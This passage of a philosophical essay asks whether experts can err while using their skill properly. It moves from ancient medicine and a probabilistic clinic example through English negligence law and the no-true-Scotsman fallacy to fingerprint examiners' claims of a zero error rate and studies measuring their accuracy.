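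Alexander also gives the example of a doctor who reasons that people who are ill in a certain way are for the most part suffering from overeating, and that bloodletting for the most part cures overeaters. The doctor infers that it is possible, though not necessary, that bloodletting will cure this patient, and opens a vein. The medicine is bad, but Alexander is right to draw such a cautious conclusion. Suppose that each "for the most part" means 70 per cent, and that bloodletting cures 70 per cent of the overeaters with these symptoms and nobody else. Then it cures 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of the people with these symptoms, so it fails slightly more often than it works even though each step in the reasoning is usually right.

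Galen was more interested in doctors' judgements. He says that nothing shows the guesswork in medicine as clearly as deciding the dose. A doctor may be certain that a patient needs a purgative and still be unsure how much to give. In his view, general facts about a disease can be certain, but a doctor who treats an individual has to conjecture. He calls a conjecture "technical" when the doctor bases it on the knowledge and rules of the art, and he places it between exact knowledge and total ignorance. Some diagnoses, such as inflammation after an obvious injury, are certain, while others are technical conjectures, which are mostly correct. A doctor cannot make a technical conjecture about whether a neighbour's dog will bark and keep the patient awake.

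Di Piazza concludes that for Galen conjecture was almost a necessary evil, inferior to the geometrical proofs he admired. Hébrard thinks Galen explained fallibility better than the philosophers did. Either way, Galen accepts that an expert can use the art properly and still reach a false verdict, which is enough for the fallibilist view.

### A hundred patients with the same findings

A simplified case shows how an expert can err while using their skill well. Suppose a hundred patients come to a clinic with the same symptoms, scans and blood results. Ninety-five have disease A and five have disease B, and no further test can tell them apart. The doctor knows these proportions and has to name one disease for each patient.

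If she diagnoses A every time, she will be right 95 times in 100 and wrong 5 times. She may feel uneasy about never diagnosing a disease that she knows some of her patients have, so she might try matching the proportions by diagnosing A in 95 per cent of her patients and B in 5 per cent, at random. The probability that a patient has A and she diagnoses A is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the probability that a patient has B and she diagnoses B is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. These add up to 0.905, so on average she is right only 90.5 times in 100.

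No other mixture of the two diagnoses helps. If she says A with probability *p*, her chance of being right is 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which equals 0.05 + 0.90*p*. This rises with *p*, so she does best by always saying A. A doctor who picked five patients at random and told them they had B might pick the right five, but the odds against it are about 75 million to one.

A doctor following the best available practice is therefore wrong about five patients, and none of these errors is a lapse. She is rested and attentive, and she reasons correctly from everything anyone could have found out.

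The possession reading, on which the skill is absent while the person errs, has great trouble with a doctor who sees a hundred patients with the same findings, gives them all the same diagnosis, and is wrong about five. Her training and reasoning were the same each time, so the reading implies that her skill disappeared five times because of a difference inside the patients that no doctor could detect. The exercise reading, on which an error is not an exercise of the skill, does a little better. Its defender can say that "diagnosing correctly" is like "hitting the target", because success depends partly on something outside her. That is consistent, but it means that she did exactly the same thing a hundred times and exercised her skill in only ninety-five of them. It is more natural to say that she exercised it every time and was wrong in five cases.

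Real patients are never this uniform, and a better doctor will often notice something a worse one missed. The example shows that such errors are possible, but not how many real errors are like this.

### The patient as an individual

A defender of the strict view may object that the missing test only shows that medicine is unfinished. In a complete medicine the test would exist, and a doctor with complete skill would use it. *Toward a theory of medical fallibility*, a 1975 paper by the philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre, argues that completing the science would not be enough. They start from the common assumption that scientific error has only two sources, which they call ignorance (nobody knew enough) and ineptitude (somebody failed to apply what people already knew). They add a third source, which they call necessary fallibility.

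Gorovitz and MacIntyre contrast ice cubes with hurricanes. One ice cube is much like another, and anyone who knows the general laws can predict that it will melt in an oven. A hurricane has its own history and keeps interacting with its surroundings. To predict it perfectly, a meteorologist would also need to understand the polar ice and the Gulf Stream perfectly, and the hurricane in turn affects them, so she would end up needing a complete description of the world. Patients, they argue, are more like hurricanes. The best generalizations about them begin "characteristically and for the most part", and an exception is no reason to abandon such a generalization. Gorovitz and MacIntyre blame Aristotle's influence for the neglect of individuals in science, though Aristotle himself had used almost the same phrase for almost the same purpose.

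One of their examples is smallpox vaccination, which by their figures caused a dangerous reaction in one person in 1,200. They agree that something must distinguish the people who react badly, and a later test might have detected it, in which case ordinary ignorance caused the harm. A better example is their imaginary physician who knows every general principle that medicine could ever discover. He would still have to find out what was peculiar to each patient, and even his inquiries could do unexpected harm. For instance, a surgeon who takes a liver sample to settle a diagnosis may cause bleeding that kills the patient.

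The physician in this example is still ignorant about the patient in front of him, but no advance in general medical science would remove that ignorance. A defender of the strict view could stretch "medical skill" to include complete knowledge of every patient and everything that might affect them. No one will ever have that skill, though, so the claim that it never errs would not apply to any doctor.

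Brendan Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, objects to the whole approach. He finds it counterintuitive to treat error as a necessary consequence of reasoning from past cases to new ones. Following Wittgenstein, he argues instead that the general terms doctors use, such as the names of diseases, have borderline cases, so some medical judgements have no sharp answer even under the best circumstances. This probably explains some disputes about whether a doctor erred, since a patient may fall so evenly between two diagnoses that neither is clearly wrong. But it doesn't explain the five errors at the clinic, because those patients definitely had B.

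Even if some medical error is unavoidable, the share may be small. A writer for MDDUS, a British organization that defends doctors against claims, accepts that some error is unavoidable but thinks the vast majority of the claims it handles probably come from ineptitude. That is weak evidence about error in general, since patients are more likely to claim when they suspect bad practice. Gorovitz and MacIntyre complained in 1975 that doctors didn't keep the records that would settle the matter. They knew of no profession except British horse-racing journalism that published all its predictions, right and wrong. Researchers have since measured error rates in some fields, including fingerprint examination.

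### Giving skill the credit

The strongest argument for the strict view was about credit. If Diana can use her skill in full and still miss, her hits seem to owe something to luck. Ernest Sosa, whose account of knowledge Kern attacks, answers this in *Judgment and Agency* (2015) by dividing a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. The seat of a driver's competence is her underlying skill, which she keeps even when asleep. Her shape is her condition at the time, such as being awake and sober, and her situation includes the light and the state of the road. A drunk driver has the seat without the shape, which explains why it can seem true both that she can drive and that she can't.

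Even when all three are in place, Sosa requires only that the person would succeed reliably enough if she tried. To decide whether she deserves credit for a particular success, he asks whether it manifests her competence. Imagine that Diana shoots well, a gust of wind blows her arrow off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back into the bullseye. Her shot was skilful and hit the target, but the hit does not manifest her skill, as it would have on a still day. Whether a hit manifests skill depends on how it came about, so a hit can be credited to skill even though skill does not guarantee one.

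The clinic is a harder case for Sosa than the archery range. When the doctor says A to a patient who has A, her knowledge of the two diseases explains why she said it. But she had no way of telling whether this patient was one of the five, and she would have said A either way. She is in much the same position as a man who believes, before the draw, that his lottery ticket will lose. He is almost certainly right, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it. Perhaps the doctor doesn't know that this patient has A either. A follower of Kern could insist that she doesn't and still accept that she is using her skill properly, provided that a skilled diagnosis need not always amount to knowledge.

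### Where the law puts the blame

If errors can come from good practice, then a patient who suffers one has not necessarily been wronged. The Roman writer Celsus, who called medicine a conjectural art in the first century CE, treated some errors as worse than others. Luthon (2022), in *La place de l’erreur dans la conception de l’art médical chez Celse*, compares two of his cases. Celsus says a quartan fever, which recurs every third day, kills nobody, so if it turns into a dangerous daily fever, either the patient or the doctor is at fault (*culpa*). One kind of tertian fever is easily mistaken for another disease, and patients die because their doctors misjudge when to feed them. Celsus calls this an error (*error*). Patients may die in either case, so Luthon concludes that Celsus grades blame by how easily the doctor could have avoided the mistake. Celsus rarely uses either noun, so his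 choice of word proves little, but the mistake is easier to avoid in the first case.

English law drew a similar line in two cases. John Bolam broke his hips in 1954 while receiving electroconvulsive therapy for depression. The doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and nobody had held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to take either precaution. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of skilled doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

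In *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981), a senior registrar, Mr Jordan, had tried to deliver a baby with forceps, given up, and performed a caesarean. The child suffered severe brain damage, and his family claimed that Jordan had pulled too long and too hard. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning said that an error of judgement is not negligence. The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed that Jordan was not liable, because the evidence did not show negligence, but it rejected Denning's general statement. An error of judgement is negligent if a reasonably competent practitioner acting with ordinary care would not have made it, and not otherwise.

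This test makes sense only if competent, careful doctors sometimes make errors. If Thrasymachus were right in the sense he intended, any error a court found would be an absence of skill, and only its cause would be left to discuss. But the test doesn't quite match the fallibilist view either, because its standard is a *reasonably* competent doctor. The doctor at the clinic would pass easily, since nobody could have done better. A surgeon who mistook one duct for another in a confusing case might also pass, if careful surgeons occasionally do that, even though the best surgeon in the country would have seen the difference. Passing the test therefore doesn't imply that she used her skill perfectly.

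Gorovitz and MacIntyre wanted to separate blame from results even further. They held that injury does not prove fault, and that a doctor who breaks the rules of good practice should face sanctions even when no one is hurt. An English negligence claim, by contrast, requires harm. Suppose a second doctor at the clinic doesn't look at the findings, says B to a patient on a whim, and happens to be right. The patient has no negligence claim, but on their view the profession should still discipline the doctor.

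### "Probably A"

The strict view's best reply is that the doctor at the clinic makes no error if she says "probably A". She could say this to all hundred patients, including the five with B, and each time it would be the correct conclusion from the evidence. Her mistake, if she made one, was to say just "A", which claimed more than she knew. The reply fits what Socrates says in the *Charmides*, that people who know what they don't know will live free from error.

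The reply succeeds for verdicts of this form. One wet day does not refute a forecaster who gave a 95 per cent chance of a dry day, and she would look worse if it never rained on the days she gave that forecast. The reply is also good advice, since many experts sound more certain than they should.

But the patients need treatment as well as a diagnosis. Suppose nobody can safely take the drugs for A and B together. If the doctor gives everyone the drug for A, five people get the wrong drug, even if she wrote "probably" in their notes. And if the wrong drug does more than nineteen times as much harm to a patient with B as to a patient with A, she should give all hundred patients the drug for B, even though it is the wrong drug for ninety-five of them.

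A defender of Thrasymachus can correctly answer that the doctor chose the right drug *given her evidence*, and a fallibilist will agree. Both sides accept that she reasoned well and that some patients got the wrong drug. They disagree only about whether to call her giving those patients the wrong drug an error.

Even a judgement of probability can be wrong without any lapse in skill. Suppose the doctor took her figure of 95 per cent from the records of a hundred earlier patients, and the true share of A among such patients is 90 per cent. By chance alone, a sample of that size will contain 95 or more cases of A about 6 times in 100. If hers is one of those samples, she will tell patients they have a 95 per cent chance of having A when the true figure is 90, although her records are accurate and her arithmetic is correct. Giving a range wouldn't remove the problem, because even a properly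 calculated 95 per cent confidence interval misses the true value about one time in twenty. She could say only "my records suggest about 95 per cent", which is true, but then she would be describing her records and no longer giving the patient a diagnosis.

The reply also doesn't help Thrasymachus, who needed rulers whose laws always benefit them. A ruler who enacts whatever will *probably* benefit him will sometimes pass a law that harms him, and a subject who obeys it again acts both justly and not justly.

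## The charge that the claim is true only by definition

A doctor who retreats to "probably A" avoids error by claiming less, but many commentators think that Thrasymachus avoids it merely by changing what the word "doctor" means. Nawar quotes Annas' complaint that Thrasymachus saves his consistency by a "verbal move" and that the result "flouts our beliefs about doctors". Other commentators, among them R. C. Cross and A. D. Woozley in 1964, turn the complaint into a dilemma. If Thrasymachus means real doctors, his claim is false, because they do make mistakes. If he means perfect doctors, it is true, but only because nobody would call a doctor perfect if she made mistakes.

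The second half of the dilemma is the emptiness objection, that the claim is true only by definition and gives no information about how often real experts are right. The objection applies even if we leave out perfect doctors. On the exercise reading, Thrasymachus is talking about the real surgeon who cut the wrong duct. He agrees that she cut it and denies only that the cut was an exercise of her skill. Nothing in her record could prove him wrong, because he would say the same about any other mistake she made.

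The possession reading is riskier, because it implies that the surgeon lost her skill and then got it back. If we judge whether she had the skill by her training and the rest of her morning's work, she had it throughout, and the claim is false. If we judge only by whether she cut the right duct, the claim is again true by definition.

### Medicine without the doctor

In *Émile*, his 1762 book on education, Rousseau considers whether a boy should ever see a doctor. He tells people who call medicine infallible to let it come without the doctor. In the French text on Rousseau Online, he adds that as long as medicine and the doctor come together, there is a hundred times more to fear from the artist's errors than to hope from the art's help.

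Rousseau can grant that medicine is infallible because doing so makes no difference to the boy. If infallible medicine reaches patients only through fallible doctors, the doctors will cure and harm them exactly as often as if the medicine were fallible too. He says patients need a way to tell the medicine that heals from the medicine that kills. He also notices that a doctor can easily protect his record by taking credit when a child recovers and saying the family called him too late when a child dies.

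Rousseau gives no evidence for his figure of a hundred, or for his conclusion that medicine is "fatal to mankind". But his answer to the people who call medicine infallible depends on neither. If doctors do much more good than harm, the boy should see one because of that record.

### The sponger who never goes hungry

Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century CE, makes the same objection by parody in *De parasito sive artem esse parasiticam* (translated by A. M. Harmon in 1921). In it, a man called Simon lives by eating at rich men's tables and maintains that this is an art. He borrows the Stoic definition of an art as a set of pieces of knowledge used together for some useful end. He argues that sponging qualifies because a parasite has to know which hosts are worth cultivating and how to please them, and because nothing is more useful than eating and drinking. He even thinks it safer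 than the other arts, since good helmsmen have been shipwrecked and expert drivers thrown from their seats, but nobody can name a parasite who suffered anything of the kind.

His friend Tychiades later objects that a parasite must at least be distressed when he has no food. Simon replies that a man who lacks food is not a parasite, just as a man who lacks bravery is not brave. When Tychiades asks whether a parasite will therefore never lack food, Simon says yes. A little later, Lucian has him prove in the same way that no parasite ever commits a crime, since a parasite who commits adultery, for example, stops being a parasite and becomes an adulterer.

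Anyone thinking of taking up sponging would want to know how often spongers go without dinner, but Simon no longer counts those days. The parody is a little unfair to Thrasymachus, who at least explains error as a failure of the person's knowledge. Simon may know just as much about sponging on the days he goes hungry, and may miss dinner only because his host is out of town.

### No true Scotsman

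Antony Flew gave this kind of move its modern name. In *Thinking about Thinking*, Flew (1975) imagines a Scottish chauvinist who reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads that Angus MacSporran in Aberdeen has behaved even worse. Flew says he ought to withdraw his claim, perhaps replacing it with a weaker one about most Scots. Instead he says, "No true Scotsman would do such a thing!"

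Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* explains how a claim loses its content when someone makes it true by definition. "All swans are white" is an interesting claim about birds, although it is false. "All true swans are white", from someone who won't count a black bird as a true swan, is true but no more informative than "all white swans are white". The page also discusses a statement in the Alcoholics Anonymous handbook that no real alcoholic ever recovers control of his drinking. If a drinker who recovers control was therefore never a real alcoholic, nobody can be sure that a man is one until he dies. Similarly, a patient who took Thrasymachus at his word couldn't be sure she had seen a doctor until she knew whether he had made a mistake.

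The chauvinist may not have committed a fallacy. *Defining the No True Scotsman Fallacy* (2011), a blog post, points out that redefining a word is not an inference, so it can't be a bad inference. The post quotes a dictionary in which Flew says the real danger is that the speaker may persuade himself and others that his *original* claim has turned out not to be false.

Some redefinitions are also reasonable, and Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, suggests that disputes about classification may be among the cases where the move is no fallacy. Love of All Wisdom (2014), another blog, gives the example of someone who says that all fish breathe through gills rather than lungs. When somebody mentions whales, he replies that whales aren't truly fish. His answer has the same form as the chauvinist's, but it is a good one, because biologists have independent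 reasons to class whales as mammals, such as the fact that they feed their young on milk. His claim about fish can also still be refuted. It is in fact false, since some lungfish have to come up for air and biologists still call them fish.

Thrasymachus at first seems guilty of this charge. He admits that rulers err, takes the admission back only when he sees where it leads, and then claims to have meant the new answer from the start. This is the danger that Flew describes. Thrasymachus' definition of justice was about the people who actually govern cities, and he now talks as if that definition still stood. He doesn't keep to the new meaning either. Shorey remarks in his notes to Plato that anyone who substitutes an ideal for the concrete man must do so consistently. But when Socrates argues that the ideal ruler would serve his subjects, Thrasymachus goes back to the actual rulers who exploit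 theirs.

Other evidence favours Thrasymachus. He says openly that he is moving from a loose way of speaking to a precise one, which the chauvinist never does. His explanation of error is also general, and covers doctors and calculators as well as rulers. Nawar denies that Thrasymachus made the view up to escape from Socrates, since some medical writers held much the same view for their own reasons.

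The charge therefore succeeds against Thrasymachus' use of "ruler" and mostly fails against his claim about craftsmen. But a claim can be empty even if nobody invented its definitions to win an argument. "No bachelor is married" uses the ordinary definition of "bachelor", and we can't learn from it how many men are married. To find out whether the claim about craftsmen has any content, we would have to ask Thrasymachus what erring craftsman would count against it, as a lungfish counts against "no fish breathes air". If he answers that nothing could, we can't learn from his claim how often doctors are right.

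### From "experts are right" to "this expert is right"

The claim does harm when people treat it as a reason to believe someone. Suppose a dermatologist tells a patient that his mole is harmless, and he reasons as follows:

1. Whoever acts as an expert is right.
2. This dermatologist is an expert, and she is speaking about skin.
3. So she is right that my mole is harmless.

The argument is invalid, because "expert" changes its meaning between the first two lines. The first line is true if acting as an expert means exercising the skill without error. In the second line, it means only that the dermatologist is qualified and is talking about her own subject, which is compatible with her being wrong. To repair the argument, the patient would have to add that the dermatologist is acting as an expert in the precise sense at this moment. But that already implies that she is not mistaken about the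 mole, which is what he wanted to find out.

The same mistake is easier to see with the word "know". Anyone who knows that the train leaves at six is right about it. But that doesn't give us a reason to believe a stranger on the platform who says he knows when the train leaves.

The patient can validly reason in the other direction. If the mole turns out to be a melanoma, he can conclude that the dermatologist was not acting as an expert, in the precise sense, when she called it harmless. But by then he knows that she was wrong, so the conclusion only redescribes her mistake.

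### Where the uncertainty goes

Some simple arithmetic shows how little the client gains from the precise sense. Suppose he consults experts on 100 occasions. On 96 of them, the expert acts as an expert in the precise sense and is therefore right. On the other four she does not, but on a quarter of those, which is one occasion, she happens to be right by luck. The number of right answers is

96 × 1 + 4 × ¼ = 97.

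Another client, who has never heard of Thrasymachus, counts the right answers and says that experts are right 97 per cent of the time. Both clients should expect three wrong answers in the next hundred and take the same precautions. On either description, a clinic with 10,000 such consultations a year should expect about 300 wrong answers, and it needs a way to catch them.

The first client may feel safer because he starts from a principle with no exceptions. But he doesn't know whether the principle applies to the advice he has just received. He is no less uncertain than when he wondered whether the expert was right, because he now has to wonder whether she was acting as an expert and, if not, whether she was right by luck.

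The figures also can't be worked out from the results. Experts would again be right 97 times if they acted in the precise sense on 94 occasions and were lucky on half of the other six, or if they acted in the precise sense on 97 occasions and were never lucky on the other three. A client who knows only which answers were right can't tell which description is true, and he doesn't need to know this to decide how far to trust the next answer.

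If he could tell in advance which occasions belonged to the 96, he could follow the advice on those with complete confidence and get a second opinion on the other four, where the expert is right only one time in four. But this benefit would come entirely from the sign that let him sort the occasions. He could use that sign without saying that experts are infallible, and defining them as infallible wouldn't give him such a sign if he lacked one.

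### Standards, blame and causes

The precise sense works better as a standard than as a description. When Flew's chauvinist says that no true Scotsman would do such a thing, he may mean that a Scot ought to be ashamed of doing it, which is not an empty claim. A senior surgeon may likewise tell a trainee that a surgeon never cuts a duct before identifying it. She knows that surgeons sometimes do, but she is telling him how to operate. Her rule is useful because he can follow it before anyone knows how the operation will turn out. Telling him only that a real surgeon never cuts the wrong duct would not teach him how to avoid cutting it.

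Separating the doctor from medicine can also help people to place blame. The people Rousseau was mocking had a point, since one botched operation is a better reason to retrain the surgeon than to give up surgery. But if a hospital blames every death on its doctors, no death can count against a treatment. If a drug killed one patient in fifty even when doctors prescribed it correctly, a hospital that believed medicine itself never fails would discipline those doctors one after another and go on using the drug. Fingerprint examiners have similarly separated the method from the examiner to claim a zero error rate for the method.

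Thrasymachus' remark that people err when their knowledge fails them is most useful as a hypothesis about a particular mistake. It gives the hospital a reason to ask why the surgeon cut the duct, instead of accepting the cut as one of the three errors expected in every hundred cases. Perhaps the camera angle hid the place where the ducts join, or perhaps nobody had taught her about an unusual arrangement of them. The hospital can do something about either. But sometimes there is no such cause, as with the five patients at the clinic whose disease no test could reveal. An investigator who insists that the doctor must have lacked some skill in those cases will blame someone who did everything right.

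## Fingerprint examiners and the claim of a zero error rate

Fingerprint examiners have used a version of Thrasymachus' distinction in criminal trials. The best-known case began in 1991, when two men robbed an armoured-car employee of about $20,000 in North Philadelphia. A third man drove them away in a stolen car, which they later abandoned. The FBI identified fingerprints on the gear lever and the driver's door as Byron Mitchell's. Judge Becker (2004) wrote in *United States of America v. Byron Mitchell* that the other evidence against Mitchell was limited, and that an appeal court had overturned his first conviction because the trial judge had wrongly admitted an anonymous note. Before the retrial, Mitchell's lawyers challenged the fingerprint evidence, and the trial court held a five-day hearing on it. Stephen Meagher, an FBI agent, testified there in July 1999 that fingerprint identification,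 as a method, had an error rate of zero.

### How examiners compare prints

The prints investigators recover from a crime scene, called latent prints, are usually smudged or distorted fragments about a fifth of the size of a full print. An examiner compares a latent print with a clear print from a known person using a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). She first analyses the latent print, noting the overall pattern, the places where ridges end or fork, and sometimes details as fine as sweat pores. She also looks for signs that the finger slipped or touched the surface twice. Next she compares these features with those of the known print. She then evaluates whether the prints agree and, if so, whether they agree in enough detail to have come from the same finger. Finally, a second examiner repeats the process to verify her conclusion.

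David Ashbaugh, a Canadian police sergeant, explained these steps at the Mitchell hearing. He regarded the comparison as objective but called the judgement that there is enough detail "a subjective decision". Judge Pollak relied on the same testimony in a later case, *United States of America v. Carlos Ivan Llera Plaza* (2002). Pollak notes that the FBI gave up requiring a minimum number of matching points in the late 1940s, so an examiner may accept a few points in a very clear print or many points in a blurred one.

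Fingerprint examiners could not avoid error by saying "probably A", as the doctor at the clinic could. In 1979 their professional body, the International Association for Identification, declared that a member who testified to a "possible, probable, or likely" identification was guilty of unbecoming conduct. In 1980 it exempted members whom a court would otherwise punish. The criminologist Simon Cole says in *More than Zero* (2005) that no other forensic experts worked under such a restriction. An examiner could either identify or exclude someone with complete certainty, or give no conclusion.

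US courts had meanwhile begun to ask how often experts are wrong. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable, and ordinarily to consider the known or potential error rate of a technique. It extended this approach to other expert testimony in 1999. Examiners had been giving evidence for most of a century, but nobody had studied their accuracy on a large scale, so Meagher had no good figure to offer.

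### The method and the practitioner

Meagher told the court that error can be methodological or practitioner error. He said that if an examiner follows the scientific method, the error in the analysis and comparison will be zero. The examiner's subjective opinion, he said, comes in only at the evaluation, and any error there is the practitioner's. Asked for the error rate of his work, he replied, "As applied to the scientific methodology, it's zero."

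He later illustrated the point with arithmetic, as Thrasymachus had. If one of a roomful of mathematicians working on a complex problem added 2 and 2 and got 5, nobody would conclude that addition is invalid, only that one mathematician had made a mistake.

This is the best defence of separating the method from the practitioner, and it works for addition. The rules of addition determine the right answer, so anyone can see that the mathematician broke them. The separation can also be useful. Cole grants that an official deciding whether to spend money on pilot training or mechanical inspections needs to know how many crashes are caused by pilot error and how many by mechanical failure.

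But fingerprint examiners have no rule that determines the answer. Evaluation, the step that Meagher assigned to the practitioner, is the "E" in ACE-V and so is part of the method. In this step, the examiner decides whose finger left the print. Under the profession's guidelines, the detail was sufficient when the examiner determined that it was adequate, so an examiner could go through every step and still name the wrong person. Cole compares an error rate for the method without the examiner to the crash rate of a car that nobody is driving. He also points out that a juror resembles a passenger deciding whether to board a plane, who needs to know the risk of a crash from any cause.

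Examiners usually explained a known error by saying that the person who made it was incompetent or hadn't followed the method. Cole found that their only evidence for this was typically the error itself, which made the claim of a zero error rate true by definition.

Cole describes a second way of discounting errors, which is to assign them to the past. Bruce Budowle, an FBI scientist, testified at the Mitchell hearing that he tends to misspell "separate", but that a spell checker now prevents the mistake, so it would be unfair to count his old misspellings towards an error rate. He called an error rate "a wispy thing like smoke". Budowle was partly right, since a laboratory that has corrected a fault will do better than its record suggests. But somebody still has to measure how well it does now, and he said that this could not be done. If every error becomes irrelevant once somebody corrects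 its cause, no record can ever count against current practice. Cole lists twenty-two known cases in which examiners attributed a print to the wrong person, and he suspects that most such errors never come to light.

Some examiners, when pressed, said they meant only that no two people have the same fingerprints. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that an examiner can always tell whose finger left a smudged fragment. Cole remarks that an eyewitness could claim a zero error rate on the same grounds, because she saw only one person. Examiners also did not always limit their claim to the uniqueness of fingerprints. In a 2003 television interview, Meagher identified a print and, when asked, put the chance that it belonged to someone else at zero.

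### What the judges made of it

In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), a federal judge in Indiana admitted fingerprint evidence. He called the claim of a zero error rate "breathtaking", but noted that the government had qualified it by conceding that individual examiners can err. Even allowing for such errors, he thought the rate was "vanishingly small" when opposing lawyers could test the evidence. The appeal court credited Meagher's testimony that the rate was "essentially zero", though neither court had a proper measurement of it.

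Pollak was more sceptical. In the Llera Plaza murder case in January 2002, he assumed for the sake of argument that the method had no error, but held that practitioners' errors were what mattered in law. Carolina Academic Press' *Fingerprint Evidence* explains that he ruled that an expert could not tell the jury that two prints matched. He also rejected the argument that a century of cross-examination had tested the technique, because *Daubert* called for scientific testing.

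The prosecution asked Pollak to reconsider and produced the results of the FBI's internal proficiency tests, in which its examiners had made no false identifications. Allan Bayle, a retired Scotland Yard examiner, testified that his old colleagues would "fall about laughing" if someone gave them those tests. Pollak agreed that the tests were poor, but in March he reversed his ruling, partly because Meagher knew of no wrong identification by an FBI examiner and the defence had not produced one. The law professor Michael Dorf (2002), in *Admitting Error and Admitting Fingerprints*, found the reversal surprising from so careful a judge.

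Mitchell, meanwhile, had lost his retrial. On 29 April 2004 the appeal court upheld his conviction and accepted that a method can have an error rate distinct from a practitioner's. The court took the method's rate to mean something like the rate across the whole profession. That distinction is sensible, but people can measure a profession's error rate, and it need not be zero.

The judges concluded that the error rate was very low, partly because of a survey by Meagher. He had sent the two prints from the car, along with Mitchell's own prints, to police agencies in every state. Over three quarters of those that made the comparison matched both prints to Mitchell. Meagher then sent the others enlarged photographs with red dots on the supposed points of agreement, and they all changed their minds. Cole objects that the survey could hardly have revealed a false identification, because Mitchell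 was the only candidate and the court took it for granted that the prints were his.

### The Madrid bombing

Less than a month after the Mitchell ruling, the FBI apologized to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Bombs on trains in Madrid had killed 191 people on 11 March, and the Spanish police had found a print on a bag of detonators. They could not identify it, so they emailed it to other police forces. Mayfield's prints were in the FBI's database because of a 1984 arrest and his military service, and a senior FBI examiner declared "a 100% identification". A supervisor and a retired examiner with over thirty years' experience verified it. Mayfield said he had not left the United States in ten years, and he had no passport, but the authorities held him for two weeks. A respected independent examiner then agreed with the FBI that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. The Spanish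 police attributed it to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

The Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the two prints were unusually alike. After the examiners noticed some real similarities, they began to see further details in the smudged print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's. They also explained away differences that should have stopped them, and they did not seriously reconsider when the Spanish police told them in April that the prints did not match. An earlier FBI report had recommended that, in certain cases, the verifying examiner not know the first examiner's conclusion.

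A defender of Meagher could reply that the examiners broke the method when they let Mayfield's print influence their reading of the latent one. This is a better reply than calling them incompetent, because the Inspector General found the fault by examining how they had worked. But it does little to help a defendant, because if three FBI examiners and an independent expert can depart from the method without noticing, a jury has no way of knowing when they have.

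The case also undermined Pollak's reason for changing his mind, since it proved that FBI examiners could make a false identification. Cole adds that one of the two verifiers had made false identifications in the 1970s, which the laboratory caught. These errors came out at a trial in 1998, four years before Meagher told Pollak that he knew of none. After the Mayfield case, the same verifier told a newspaper that fingerprints are "infallible".

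### Counting the errors

Cole could estimate the error rate only roughly. From a set of known wrongful convictions, he put it between 0.2 and 2.5 per cent, which he treated as a lower bound. He also used the results of proficiency tests that laboratories completed by post. On the 1995 test, about one participant in five made at least one false identification. Over all the tests, examiners made false identifications in about 0.8 per cent of comparisons. Nobody supervised the tests or knew how hard they were compared with real cases, so the true rate could have been higher or lower.

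*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large study of examiners' accuracy, which the FBI ran with the research company Noblis. The researchers gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. Each pair had a latent print and a known print, and the researchers knew whether both came from the same finger. They made the pairs difficult on purpose, searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints from different fingers. The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1 per cent. They made far more false exclusions, ruling out 7.5 per cent of the pairs that came from the same finger.

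To test what verification adds, the Miami-Dade police gave 80 latent prints to 109 examiners, who compared them with known fingerprints and palm prints (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*). Working alone, the examiners made 42 false identifications, a rate of 3.0 per cent, and wrongly excluded the true source 7.5 per cent of the time. Many of the false identifications looked like clerical slips, though the researchers couldn't be certain. A clerical slip is a clear case of a lapse, but if it puts the wrong name in a report, it harms the person named as much as a misread print would.

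When other examiners verified the conclusions, the rate of false identifications fell to zero and the rate of false exclusions to 2.9 per cent. Unlike Meagher's zero, this one came from an experiment that could have produced another number. But it rests on only seventeen false identifications sent for ordinary verification. Even if verifiers endorsed one false identification in ten, there would be about one chance in six that they would catch all seventeen. In another version of the experiment, participants saw two previous conclusions before giving their own, and they agreed with a colleague's false identification 3.5 per cent of the time.

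The FBI repeated its study in 2022, after a larger search system had replaced the old one. Examiners worried that a bigger database would turn up more prints that look alike but come from different people. Hicklin and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different fingers. The examiners wrongly identified 0.2 per cent of the pairs from different fingers and wrongly excluded 4.2 per cent of the pairs from the same finger. The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. The 4.2 per cent should be compared with 5.3 per cent in 2011, because both figures include prints that examiners set aside as useless. The 2011 figure of 7.5 per cent leaves those prints out.

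A rate of 0.2 per cent means that examiners wrongly identified one pair in 500 when the prints came from different fingers. A jury, however, wants to know how many *identifications* are wrong. The examiners correctly identified 62.6 per cent of the pairs from the same finger, so an average participant with 100 pairs made

20 × 0.626 = 12.5 correct identifications and 80 × 0.002 = 0.16 false ones.

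Roughly one identification in eighty was therefore wrong. In the 2011 study, where most pairs came from the same finger, about one in 500 was wrong. The figure for real cases depends on how often the police submit the right person's prints and on whether someone catches the errors.

All these examiners knew they were taking part in a study. To test examiners in conditions closer to ordinary work, some laboratories hide test prints among real cases. CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center put 376 such prints into 144 test cases over two years.

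### Are the errors lapses?

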